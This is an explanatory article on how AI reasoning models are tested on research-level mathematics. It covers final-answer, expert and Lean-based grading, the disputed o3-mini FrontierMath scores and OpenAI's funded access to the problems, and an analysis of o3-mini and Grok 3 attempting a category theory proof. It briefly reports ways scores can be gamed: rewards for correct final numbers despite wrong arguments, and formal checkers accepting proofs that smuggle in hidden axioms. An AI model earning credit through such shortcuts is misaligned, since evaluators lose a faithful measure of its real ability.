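# Testing AI reasoning models on research-level mathematics with expert graders

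## Terms, and three ways to check a model's mathematics

Expert-graded tests of research mathematics measure whether an AI system can prove the kind of statement professional mathematicians work on. A mathematician supplies a problem, a model writes a full solution, and specialists in the problem's field judge it. Mathematicians have run such tests since 2025, partly because most earlier benchmarks used contest questions. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) describes contest questions as an artificial domain that does not reflect what researchers do. Many benchmarks also graded only the final answer, which can be right when the reasoning is wrong.

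The systems under test are reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long intermediate working before they answer. A model often runs inside a harness, software that calls the model many times, divides the work and checks drafts. First Proof (2026), the project that grew out of the paper of that name, warns in its glossary that the same model can perform very differently in different harnesses. A score therefore measures the model and harness together. A model is open-weight if its developer has published the trained parameters, so that anyone can run it.

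### What counts as research-level

A research-level problem is the kind of question that arises in a mathematician's own research, whether or not a human has already solved it. The term describes where a question comes from, so a research-level problem can be easier than a hard contest question.

Proving such statements is only part of research. Abouzaid and colleagues distinguish it from choosing questions and inventing definitions and theories, and they test only the proving. Their example is the Poincaré conjecture, a question about three-dimensional shapes. Perelman could prove it only because Thurston had developed a new way of thinking about geometric objects and Hamilton had invented a new kind of dynamics for how they change. A test that starts from a finished statement cannot measure work like Thurston's.

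Test-makers use three kinds of problems. The first kind, graduate exercises, comes from courses and textbooks. These exercises are a borderline case of research-level mathematics, since researchers use such facts but no longer investigate them. The grader knows exactly what a good proof looks like, but the model's training data may include one, because books, lecture notes and online forums contain many solutions.

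Lemmas are statements that mathematicians prove on the way to larger theorems. A lemma that has been proved but not yet published makes a good test problem because an expert already has a proof and there is no copy online for a model to find. But Abouzaid and colleagues estimate that a typical mathematician might create and settle only a few suitable questions a year. They also limited the human proofs to roughly five pages, so many of their questions are parts of future papers and would not be publishable alone.

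Open problems have no known solution when the test-maker sets them, so no answer can leak, and a correct proof is a contribution to mathematics as well as a test result. But whoever lists a problem as open may not know of an existing solution, and one sometimes turns up in an old journal. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI in formal mathematics, that obscure problems are not necessarily difficult. Some problems stay open mainly because few people have tried them.

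### Checking the answer

Suppose a test problem is to find the remainder when 2³⁴⁰ is divided by 341. A model answers 1, on the grounds that 341 is prime and that, by Fermat's little theorem, 2ᵖ⁻¹ leaves remainder 1 when divided by any odd prime p.

The remainder is indeed 1, but 341 is 11 × 31, so the theorem does not apply and the argument is invalid. The same argument would also give a remainder of 1 for 3³⁴⁰, when the actual remainder is 56. A correct argument for 2³⁴⁰ is just as short. Since 2¹⁰ = 1024 = 3 × 341 + 1, 2¹⁰ leaves remainder 1, and so does its 34th power, 2³⁴⁰.

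**Comparing the final answer.** A short-answer benchmark checks only a final number or formula, usually with a program, and would mark the answer about 341 correct. The comparison takes almost no work, so test-makers can ask many questions and repeat each one as often as they like. FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred unpublished expert-level problems, works this way. Writing the questions is the hard part, because each needs a short, unique answer that is hard to guess, whereas a research question usually calls for a proof or a counterexample. Answers that a program can mark also suit reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards correct outputs, as Abouzaid and colleagues note. A developer can therefore train a model on the exact skill the benchmark measures, and the model earns the full reward for a correct final number even if its argument is wrong.

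Some models seem to reach right answers through wrong reasoning more often than others. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) cites earlier work in which the gap between correct answers and correct reasoning widened as models grew. In its own experiments, the gap instead shrank for the best and largest models.

**Reading the proof.** In expert grading, mathematicians who work in the problem's field judge a full written solution. Any of them would catch a false claim such as "341 is prime". They can also accept a valid proof that is very different from the problem author's, and judge attribution, which is whether a solution credits the earlier work it relies on.

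Experts miss errors, and nearly correct proofs give them the most trouble. *QEDBENCH* (2026), a study of university-level proofs, describes solutions that are structurally sound and plausible but contain a few subtle, fatal gaps. According to the Harvard Mathematics Department, the organizers of First Proof found some solutions to their first problems nearly impossible to vet.

Reading is also slow and does not scale. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) recruited thirty referees to grade four AI systems on ten problems in June 2026. They assigned two or three referees to each solution and brought the referees together at Harvard for two days. Twice as many systems would have required twice as much reading, and few people are competent to referee a specialised problem.

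A cheaper option is to have another model grade the proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) examined the mistakes of one such grader, ProofGrader. Its scores were too high by more than one point in 10.8% of cases and too low by more than one point in 12.2%, so it had no strong bias in either direction. The scores that were too high are more worrying. ProofGrader gave credit to proofs whose sections and lemmas matched the marking scheme even though the central claim was false, and it often treated a fatal error as a missing justification. Newer graders may do better, but test-makers most need experts to catch these errors.

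**Checking a formal proof.** In a formal check, a program such as Lean verifies a proof written in a formal language, where every definition and inference is explicit. A small trusted component, the kernel, does the final checking. The bad proof about 341 cannot pass because it would need a proof that 341 is prime. If a proof passes, its conclusion follows from the stated axioms, and no expert has to check the steps.

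The kernel does not check whether the formal statement means what the original problem meant. Suppose someone translating the remainder problem into Lean adds the false hypothesis "341 is prime". The bad proof would then pass, and so would a proof of any other remainder, because anything follows from a false hypothesis. Logicians call such a theorem vacuous. These errors occur in practice. Jiang and colleagues cite an audit that certified 398 defects in five Lean benchmarks and their offshoots, including vacuous theorems, unsound axioms and statements with counterexamples. They also describe checking set-ups that accepted proofs in which a hidden axiom replaced a missing step. A stricter kernel-level check rejected some of these proofs. A formal check also cannot show that a theorem is new or that its proof gives proper credit.

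Most of the human work comes before the check. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original, even if a model did the translating. Someone also has to define any concepts missing from mathlib, Lean's main library, so the method is harder to use in fields that mathlib covers thinly. Once the statement is in place, checking a proof takes so little effort that a model can make many attempts. Jiang and colleagues collect published results for one set of 244 competition and course-level theorems, in which the number of attempts per theorem ranges from one to more than 25,000.

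### Where a correct proof can come from

None of these checks shows how a model arrived at a correct proof. The usual worry is contamination, which means that a problem's solution, or a closely related one, is in the model's training data or in sources the model can look up. *ReverseMath* (2026) notes that fixed public question sets become more exposed as models grow and encounter the questions repeatedly. Keeping a solution unpublished prevents contamination by an exact copy but does much less about closely related results, since nobody has a full list of those for a given lemma.

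A model can produce a correct proof in three ways. Recall means reproducing a solution from the literature. Adaptation means carrying a known proof over to a new but similar problem. Derivation means reaching a proof whose main idea does not appear in closely related literature.

Recall in this sense is broader than memorization, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines as near-exact reproduction of text the model has seen before. Memorization typically survives only small changes of wording. A model that finds a proof through a web search and rewrites it in different notation has still recalled it.

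For a textbook problem, all three explanations predict success. The number 341 is itself a textbook example, the smallest composite number for which the Fermat argument gives the right remainder with base 2, so a model might produce the remainder 1 from memory. The three predictions start to differ as problems become less like those in the literature.

| Explanation | Known problem in new wording | New problem near a known proof | New problem with no known proof nearby |
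| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recall | Success, unless the model had memorized only the wording | Failure | Failure |
| Adaptation | Success | Success, with errors where the two problems differ | Failure |
| Derivation | Success if the problem is within the model's reach | Success if within reach | About as much success as on other problems of equal difficulty |

Rewording a problem is the easiest of these approaches. For *MathAdv* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, experts rewrote selected problems by hand so that they looked substantially different but needed the same mathematical ideas. This can reveal that a model memorized the text, but it cannot show whether the model adapted a known proof or derived its own, because the known proof still works if the model recognizes the problem.

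Separating those two requires changing the mathematics itself. The geometer Richard Schwartz gave First Proof a variant of his published theorem on how short a paper Möbius band can be for its width. He stated in advance that a system could not apply the published paper's results directly. It would have to find its own proof, or recognise that the paper was relevant, understand its arguments and adapt them to a different class of maps. He also expected that a good graduate student who knew the published solution could prove the variant fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know it might need years.

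Problems far from the literature tend to be harder for everyone, so a lower score on them is not enough to rule out derivation. The comparison in the last column of the table has to hold difficulty roughly constant, and there is no agreed way to measure difficulty. A single proof can also mix the three, with one step recalled and the next derived, which is why the definition of derivation refers to the main idea.

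Distance from the literature is hard to measure too. *PriorProof* (Somani, 2026) offers one method for proofs written in Lean. It lists the earlier results that a proof depends on and scores how surprising that list is, given the proofs of similar theorems in an older, dated copy of mathlib. The score agreed with the majority of three expert raters on 53 of 76 comparisons, compared with the 38 expected by chance. A language model agreed with the majority on 60, but the sample is too small to establish that it was better than the score. A proof that scores as very surprising may still have a precedent in a paper that nobody has put into Lean.

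In practice, people search the literature and revise their verdicts. The Erdős problems are a large collection of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A community wiki on AI and these problems groups solutions by whether contributors knew of comparable literature beforehand, found it afterwards or have found none. Jiang and colleagues warn that an entry can change category when someone finds earlier work. A claim that a model derived a solution is therefore provisional and depends on how thoroughly people have searched.

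### What a capability limit has to specify

"Models cannot prove this" is an incomplete statement until it comes with a date, a model, a budget and a number of attempts.

The number of attempts matters because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs. If a model solves a problem on one run in ten, twenty independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Pass@N is the share of problems on which at least one of N attempts succeeds. The test in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Zibrowius, 2026) allowed for this variation by using repeated runs. Five models first attempted the questions once, three of them then had twenty runs each, and two models that think for longer had three runs each.

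A high pass@N is useful only if something can pick out the successful attempt. A program can do that for a number or a Lean proof, but an expert would have to read every attempt at an ordinary written proof. That is a good reason for expert-graded tests to be one-shot, which means a single submission per problem with no human interaction. A harness may still make many model calls before it submits, so any reported result has to state the budget (money, computing time and hours allowed).

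The date matters partly because developers release stronger models every few months and the literature changes. Once test-makers publish a problem with its solution, later models may train on it or look it up, so their success on that problem is weaker evidence that they derived the solution themselves.

Jiang and colleagues ask researchers to report more than this, including the tools a system used, its failed runs and any human intervention. Human intervention is easy to underrate. A mathematician who tells a model which of its ideas to pursue has done part of the work, and others need a full transcript to tell how much.

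## FrontierMath and the disputed scores of o3-mini, 2024 to 2025

OpenAI published its early scores on FrontierMath without most of these details. By March 2025, its small reasoning model o3-mini had scores of 11%, 20% and 32% on the benchmark, and the benchmark's makers could not fully explain the differences.

### How Epoch AI built the benchmark

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, announced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of problems written by more than 60 mathematicians, in fields from computational number theory to category theory. Every problem had to be new and unpublished. A typical problem would take a specialist hours or days to solve.

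Each answer is an integer or another exact object, such as a matrix or a symbolic expression, so a program can check it. One sample problem asks for a polynomial of degree 19 with a prescribed structure. Epoch wanted the problems to be "guessproof", so the answers are large numbers or complicated objects that a model should have less than a 1% chance of guessing without doing the mathematics. Reviewers also looked for shortcuts.

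A large answer stops blind guessing, but extrapolation is harder to rule out. Suppose the problem is to find the maximum number of regions inside a circle when straight lines join every pair of 100 points on its edge. Nobody would guess the answer, 3,926,176. But a program can count the regions for one to ten points, and the counts (1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 31 and so on) fit a polynomial of degree four. Putting 100 into that polynomial gives the right answer without any argument for why the pattern continues.

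Contributors seem to have differed in how hard they worked to prevent guessing. One, commenting under the essay *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, had treated resistance to guessing as a critical constraint. The same commenter noted that another contributor, the mathematician Daniel Litt, had written that he had not fully taken in the requirement.

Epoch sorted the problems into tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones suited to an advanced graduate student, and counts only Tier 4 as research-level. Scientific American, however, calls Tier 3 research-level. Epoch added Tier 4 later in 2025, after the o3-mini dispute, partly through a meeting of mathematicians in Berkeley.

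For the launch, Epoch tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models could run Python code, check intermediate results and revise their approach. None solved more than 2% of the problems, although the best models scored above 90% on GSM-8K and MATH, two older benchmarks of school and contest questions. Terence Tao, who had looked at some of the hardest problems, thought that in the near term only an expert in the area could solve them, or perhaps a graduate student in a related field with help from an AI and algebra software.

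### Three scores for one model

The following month OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it had solved 25% of FrontierMath. The company's chart had a lighter bar that reached 25%, which OpenAI did not explain, and a darker bar. *o3*, a forum post about the announcement, put the darker bar at about 7% and presumed that it stood for a single attempt. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reported that when Epoch tested the o3 model OpenAI released in April 2025, it scored lower than the 25% reported in December.

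Scores for OpenAI's o3-mini had a similar spread. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written in March 2025 by a former medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), quotes a score of 20% for the model at its highest reasoning setting with eight tries per problem. OpenAI reported over 32% on the first attempt when the model had a Python tool, while Epoch's own run gave 11%.

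Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, pointed out in reply that OpenAI's announcements of o3 and o3-mini each contained one score of 10% or less and another of 25% or more. Epoch's 11% was therefore close to OpenAI's lower figure for o3-mini, but OpenAI's higher scores still needed explaining.

Suppose o3-mini solved 10% of the problems on a single try. If it had the same 10% chance on every problem, eight independent tries would solve 1 − 0.9⁸ of them, or 57%. OpenAI reported 20% for eight tries. The 10% and 20% figures would both fit a model that solves a fifth of the problems about half the time and never solves the rest. Such a model would score 10% on one try and 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁸), or just under 20%, on eight. The real distribution was surely messier, but the extra tries seem mostly to have made up for unreliability on problems the model could already solve, and most of the benchmark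 remained unsolved.

Python lets a model search through cases, do exact arithmetic and test a conjecture before relying on it, which helps a lot on problems with numerical answers. But Epoch's standard test also gives models Python, so access to Python alone can't explain why one run scored 11% and the other 32%.

Epoch AI's methods document, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, notes that OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used 290. That could explain only part of the gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's. Epoch's 11% corresponds to about 32 solved problems. Even if all 32 had been among OpenAI's 180, the score on the smaller set would have been about 18%.

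Epoch's other two explanations, computing budget and harness, probably account for most of the gap. Epoch allows one submission per problem and caps the number of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. It raised the cap tenfold to one million in November 2025, so the cap was presumably about 100,000 when Epoch tested o3-mini. Glazer, who had the model's written reasoning from the high-scoring OpenAI run, described it as extremely long. In it, the model argued with itself, caught many of its own errors and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in.

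A harness can also combine several attempts. Glazer mentioned majority voting as one possibility, in which the harness runs the model many times and submits the most common answer. If a model solves a problem in 30% of runs and its wrong answers are scattered over many different numbers, the most common answer among a hundred runs will almost always be correct. If anything, Epoch's precautions against guessing make voting more effective, because two wrong runs are unlikely to produce the same large number. Written proofs don't allow this kind of vote, since two correct proofs of a theorem can look entirely different.

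Glazer was fairly sure that no member of the public could get o3-mini to perform at the higher level. If so, the two scores could both be accurate, with 11% reflecting what a mathematician could get from the model in early 2025 and 32% reflecting what OpenAI could get from it internally.

### OpenAI's access to the problems

OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark, which many people learned only after the o3 announcement. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the statements and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any company's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

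The contract also barred Epoch from publicly naming OpenAI as its sponsor without OpenAI's permission. Epoch asked for permission before the November launch, but OpenAI granted it only ahead of the o3 announcement. Epoch was allowed to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was funding the benchmark, but many of them did not know. Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have pushed harder for openness, especially towards the people writing the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

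A developer with access to the solutions could inflate a model's score by training on them. It could also use the benchmark to choose between versions of a model or training methods, which would raise the score even if no model was trained on the solutions. Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. In the comments on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a forum post about the arrangement, a sceptical reader told Epoch to get the agreement in writing and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse. OpenAI denied that FrontierMath data had guided the development of o1 or o3.

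Epoch's remedy was the holdout set, 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the statements but not the solutions. Epoch was still finalising this set when it published its clarification, so it could not have used the finished set to check the 25% score when OpenAI announced it.

Later models allow a partial test of whether access to the problems drove OpenAI's scores. OpenAI has the solutions to 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4, and Epoch withholds the other 20. If access were driving the scores, OpenAI's models should do better on the 28, but they did worse. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, five of which were withheld problems. The difference was larger for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 10 of the 20 withheld problems and 5 of the other 28, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. The numbers are small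 and the withheld problems may have been easier, but this is still good evidence against a large benefit from access on Tier 4. It is weaker evidence about o3 in December 2024, which was a different model tested on different problems.

### Did the hard tier measure research ability?

Even a score obtained fairly might not measure what people thought it did. When OpenAI announced o3's 25%, Glazer expected the model to win an easy gold medal at the IMO. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* argues that this was a mistake, partly because of how o3-mini did on different tiers. In OpenAI's run with Python, the model solved over 32% of all problems and more than 28% of those in Tier 3, the hardest tier at the time. Although it did about equally well on Olympiad-style and research-style problems, the essay guesses that it was neither as good as a bright school pupil nor as good as a researcher.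 It suggests that the scores were close because a similar share of the problems in each tier had probably turned out to need few ideas.

The premise is uncertain because OpenAI's figures are compatible with both no difference between the tiers and a large one. Epoch gives the shares of the three tiers as roughly 20%, 40% and 40%. If OpenAI's 180 problems had the same mix, 72 of them were in Tier 3, and a score of 32% overall with 28% on Tier 3 means about 35% on Tiers 1 and 2 combined. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval for that seven-point difference runs from about −7 to +20 points.

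Epoch's own test contradicts the premise more directly. At the medium reasoning setting, o3-mini did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. The essay also reports this result and acknowledges that OpenAI's method was unknown. Later models also scored much lower on Tier 4 than on the other tiers, so the tiers predict difficulty for models to some extent.

Even equal scores would not have settled the question. *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* explains, drawing on a thread by Glazer, that the difficulty ratings reflected the background a problem needs as well as the creativity. A number theorist might need weeks to learn enough algebraic geometry to start on a problem. A model that has already learned it from textbooks can start at once, so it could do well on a hard tier because of what it knows.

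Epoch AI tried to reduce this advantage in *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* by choosing problems that needed less background or suited the human participants' fields. The model o4-mini solved 22% of them, the average human team 19%, and all the teams together 35%. So the model was competitive even with some of its advantage removed, though only on questions with short answers.

The essay has a stronger argument that does not depend on tiers. Its author tried o3-mini on KöMaL, a Hungarian mathematics competition for school pupils that asks for proofs. The model solved about 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point ones, roughly the level of Hungary's best eighth-grader. One five-point problem asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once and make a jump of every positive integer length exactly once. It can, by leaping far past every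 number it has visited, jumping back to the smallest unvisited one, leaping far away again, and then making a jump of the smallest unused length. It repeats these moves forever, each time choosing leaps long enough to have new lengths. Five pupils, including an eighth-grader, solved the problem in the competition, but o3-mini gave the wrong final answer every time.

The author's explanation was that problems with numerical answers tend to need less creativity. The author had helped select problems for such contests and found creative ones surprisingly hard to write. On the AIME, an American contest with integer answers, the main idea is usually obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the hard part is calculating correctly under time pressure.

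This comparison is weak because the author used the ordinary chat interface with at most a few tries per problem, while the 32% came from OpenAI's internal set-up. Glazer's account of long, self-correcting reasoning suggests that the internal system might also have done better on KöMaL. Epoch's 11% is the fairer comparison. Even so, it is strange for a model to solve one in nine problems that take specialists hours and then fail at a problem that a 14-year-old can do. A FrontierMath score in early 2025 was a poor guide to how well a model could prove things.

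The scores were even harder to interpret because outsiders could not see the problems a model had solved. The essay recommended using proofs instead of numerical answers. Glazer wondered whether keeping the problems private was worth the trouble and suggested regularly collecting new problems, testing every model on them at once, and then publishing the problems. First Proof adopted something close to both ideas a year later.

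### Mathematicians read o3-mini's reasoning

In 2025 Epoch had mathematicians read o3-mini's raw reasoning, which required OpenAI's cooperation because outsiders could not normally see it. According to thezvi's June 2025 newsletter *AI #120*, the readers found the model extremely erudite but short on precision, creativity and depth of understanding. One mathematician, whose comment Epoch thought summed up the findings, compared it to "a keen graduate student who has read extensively" and can name many results and authors, but who an expert soon realises is mostly repeating what they have read. The model recognised relevant material well but could not extend it or apply it in a new way.

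This is strong recall with weak adaptation. It would also explain how o3-mini could do respectably on FrontierMath and badly on KöMaL. The main difficulty in a specialised problem with a numerical answer can be knowing the right theorem, whereas the grasshopper problem needs no theorem.

The judgement that the model lacked precision is compatible with Glazer's remark that it was good at catching its own errors. A model can discard enough bad calculations to reach the right number and still leave gaps that would invalidate a proof.

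Some of these weaknesses were already less pronounced by October 2025. For Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, two professional mathematicians used a newer Google model and commented on its work. Epoch concluded that the model used its knowledge better, was more precise and took a more conceptual approach to geometry. Its creativity was still limited, and it had problems with citations. Epoch also cautioned that its evaluation provided little evidence about whether the model could make interesting conjectures, generalise known results or apply a technique from one field to another.

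### Errors in the benchmark, and the scores since

At launch, Epoch's second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20, which was far below the true rate. An early sign of this came in March 2025, when *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* pointed out that the first public sample problem, online for four months by then, made no sense as stated because of a faulty definition. The contributor who wrote the problem admitted the mistake but thought "nonsense" was too harsh, since models had apparently worked out the intended question.

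In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The following month Epoch AI released a second version, described in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, so the errors affected 42% of the original 350. A wrong answer key is hard to notice in a short-answer benchmark because a model that solves the problem correctly gets a zero. A grader who reads a proof might see that the model is right.

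The early scores were therefore probably too low. If errors made a third of the problems impossible to get right, o3-mini's 11% would correspond to about 16% on the valid ones. Epoch AI's *AI in math* estimates that, as of October 2025, less than 70% of the problems were within reach of models, which had together solved 57% at least once. Some of the problems that seemed out of reach were probably unsolved only because they contained errors.

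Epoch's own runs on the first version still show how fast the models improved. The April 2025 figure for o4-mini comes from Scientific American.

| Period | Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Under 2% | Not yet written |
| Early 2025 | o3-mini, high setting | 11% | Not yet written |
| April 2025 | o4-mini | About 20% | Not yet written |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% | 10% |
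| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% |

The rows are not perfectly comparable. Epoch raised its token limit tenfold in November 2025 because models kept reaching it, and it ran GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website after its usual harness had technical problems.

By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved the last unsolved problem in Tier 4, the hardest tier, and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. AI systems had then solved every Tier 4 problem at least once, which is easier than one model solving them all in a single run. The same month, GPT-6 Astra set a record on Epoch's combined index of mathematics benchmarks. Epoch had already moved on to problems without a known answer, including the open Erdős problems that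 Burnham introduced on 1 September in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

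## A category theory exercise for o3-mini and Grok 3, April 2025

Răzvan Diaconescu, a mathematician at the Romanian Academy, gave one proof exercise to o3-mini and to Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He wanted to understand why models with high contest scores had solved only 2% of FrontierMath at its launch. He printed both answers in full in *In between myth and reality* (2025), published that April, so outsiders could read what o3-mini wrote, whereas they could not see which FrontierMath problems it had solved.

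### Choosing the exercise

Diaconescu chose category theory, an abstract language mathematicians use to describe structures and the maps between them. He wanted a field with a large literature, so that the models could easily find the basic sources, and with standard terminology, so that competing definitions would not confuse them. He also had to know the field well enough to judge the answers.

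The problem had to be short to state and fairly straightforward to solve, at the level of a graduate course exercise, but not a well-known one from a textbook. Diaconescu took one from his own monograph on model theory. It concerns inclusion systems, a concept from theoretical computer science. The paper that introduced them has over 300 citations, so the concept is well documented but not famous. He did not think this unfair to the models, because researchers mostly work on problems that few people have studied.

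### Inclusion systems and pullbacks

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. An arrow f from A to B and an arrow g from B to C combine into an arrow from A to C, which computer scientists write as f; g. Longer chains give the same result however they are bracketed, and every object has an identity arrow that leaves any arrow combined with it unchanged. In the category of sets, the objects are sets and the arrows are functions. An isomorphism is an arrow with an inverse, which for sets means a perfect one-to-one matching.

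Some functions between sets are inclusions. The inclusion of {2, 3} in {1, 2, 3} sends 2 to 2 and 3 to 3. A function that sends 2 to 1 and 3 to 2 also keeps different elements apart, but it isn't an inclusion because it renames them. An inclusion system extends this idea to other categories. It consists of two families of arrows, the abstract inclusions and the abstract surjections. Each family contains every identity arrow and is closed under composition. Two further conditions hold:

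1. The inclusions form a partial order. There is at most one inclusion from one object to another, and two objects that are included in each other are the same object.
2. Every arrow factors in exactly one way as a surjection followed by an inclusion.

For sets, the second condition means that any function first maps its domain onto its image and then includes the image in the target.

"Exactly one way" is a strict requirement. In the better-known factorisation systems, the factorisation is unique only up to isomorphism, so a renamed copy of the image would also work. Căzănescu and Roşu explain in *Weak Inclusion Systems* that computer scientists wanted something stricter because, when one software module imports another, there should be a single way to interpret the imported module inside the larger one.

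The exercise also involves pullbacks. Two arrows i: A → C and j: B → C with the same target form a cospan. A cone over it is an object P with arrows p: P → A and q: P → B such that p; i = q; j. The cone is a pullback if every other cone maps into it in exactly one way that is compatible with the arrows to A and B.

The sets A = {1, 2, 3} and B = {2, 3, 4} are both included in C = {1, 2, 3, 4}. Their intersection {2, 3}, with its inclusions in A and B, is a pullback. The set {a, b} is also a pullback if both of its arrows send a to 2 and b to 3. Any two pullbacks of the same cospan are isomorphic, but only {2, 3} has inclusions as its arrows.

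Diaconescu asked the models to prove that, in any inclusion system, if a cospan of abstract inclusions has a pullback, then it has a unique pullback made of abstract inclusions.

### The two answers

Diaconescu judged the answers under three headings: data, language and reasoning. By data he meant whether a model had found the right definitions.

Grok 3 defined a pullback correctly, matching the definition in nLab's *pullback*, a page in an online category theory reference. But it made up its definition of an inclusion system, which had no surjections, factorisation or partial order. Instead, the definition required inclusions to be closed under composition and "stable under pullbacks", meaning that in any pullback square, the arrow opposite an inclusion is also an inclusion.

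The set {a, b} is a counterexample because it is a pullback of two inclusions, but neither of its own arrows is an inclusion. Some pullback does have the property, and Diaconescu pointed out that Grok 3 had confused "exists" with "any". *Local categories* (2025), a paper on a related concept, warns that the corresponding map need not be an inclusion in every pullback.

The false assumption made the existence proof trivial because it contained almost everything Grok 3 was supposed to prove. Grok 3 applied it once to each arrow to get the pullback of inclusions. It then concluded that every pullback of the cospan consists of inclusions, on the grounds that an injection composed with a bijection is an injection. That is true, but an inclusion composed with a bijection is usually not an inclusion.

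o3-mini did better. It described a pair of families, E and I, with at most one inclusion between two objects, and it wrote that every arrow factors "essentially uniquely". Diaconescu thought that someone who already knew the definition would recognise it, but that nobody could learn it from this answer. He also complained that o3-mini relied on the term "factorisation system" without specifying which of several versions it meant.

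The word "essentially" is a more serious problem than he suggests. It normally means "up to isomorphism", and the exercise's uniqueness claim can fail under that weaker condition. For example, injections and surjections between sets form a factorisation system. If all injections counted as inclusions, {2, 3} and {a, b} would both be pullbacks of the required kind.

On language, Diaconescu objected to vague phrases in both answers and to o3-mini's notation. Most pure mathematicians write g ∘ f for f followed by g, the reverse of the order computer scientists use. o3-mini used ∘ in both orders, sometimes within one equation. For example, the map p factors as a surjection e: P → Q followed by an inclusion m: Q → A, but o3-mini wrote p = e ∘ m, which is backwards in the mathematicians' order. It then expanded i ∘ p correctly as "i after p". Moving the brackets gave i ∘ e, which makes no sense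 in either order because neither arrow ends where the other starts.

The misplaced brackets also affected the reasoning, because they made m look like the inclusion part of the whole arrow from P to C, when m; i is the real inclusion part. o3-mini then said that the two projections p and q must give the same inclusion part. Taken literally, that equates an arrow into A with an arrow into B.

### The missing proof

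o3-mini's answer used bad notation but contained a good idea. The model factored both projections and compared the results along the diagonal from P to C. Diaconescu's own solution factors only one projection and then needs an extra lemma that o3-mini's approach avoids.

Write q as a surjection e′: P → Q′ followed by an inclusion n: Q′ → B. The diagonal then has two factorisations:

p; i = e; (m; i)

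q; j = e′; (n; j)

These are the same arrow, because P is a cone. Inclusions compose to give inclusions, so each line is a surjection followed by an inclusion. Unique factorisation therefore gives e = e′, Q = Q′ and m; i = n; j. So Q, with the inclusions m and n, is also a cone.

The remaining step is to show that this cone is a pullback. o3-mini asserted that e and e′ are isomorphisms, which would be enough, since Q would then be a renamed copy of P. But it justified this only with a supposed general principle, introduced with the words "In many formulations one can prove (or assume)". Read literally, the principle would imply that every surjection is an isomorphism.

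The rest of its argument doesn't help either, because up to this point o3-mini had used only the equation p; i = q; j, which holds for every cone. For example, the set {a, b, c}, with arrows to A and B that both send a to 2 and send b and c to 3, is a cone, but its surjective part maps three elements onto {2, 3} and so has no inverse. Any valid proof therefore has to use the fact that P is a pullback.

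The proof that e is an isomorphism takes only a few lines. Since Q is a cone and P is a pullback, there is exactly one arrow u: Q → P with u; p = m and u; q = n. This arrow is the inverse of e:

- **On P.** The arrow e; u goes from P to itself. Following it with p gives e; m = p, and following it with q gives e; n = q. The identity on P does the same, and a pullback allows only one such arrow, so e; u is the identity.
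- **On Q.** The arrow u; e goes from Q to itself, and following it with m gives u; p = m. The identity on Q also gives m. Inclusions can be cancelled, as the next paragraph shows, so u; e is the identity.

Under the cancellation rule, if g; m = h; m for an inclusion m, then g = h. We can prove this by factoring g as s; k and h as t; l, where s and t are surjections and k and l are inclusions. Then s; (k; m) = t; (l; m), and unique factorisation gives s = t. Since k and l are inclusions between the same two objects, k = l and therefore g = h.

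For uniqueness, suppose R is another pullback whose arrows r: R → A and r′: R → B are inclusions. Because Q is a pullback, there is an arrow v: R → Q with v; m = r. The arrow v factors as a surjection t followed by an inclusion k, so t; (k; m) = r. Since r is an inclusion, it also factors as the identity followed by r. By unique factorisation, t is the identity, so v is an inclusion. The same argument with Q and R exchanged gives an inclusion from Q to R. The two objects include each other, so they are the same, and their arrows to A and B agree because there is at most one inclusion between two objects.

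Neither model proved this. Both ended with uniqueness up to isomorphism, which holds for every pullback in every category and so adds nothing.

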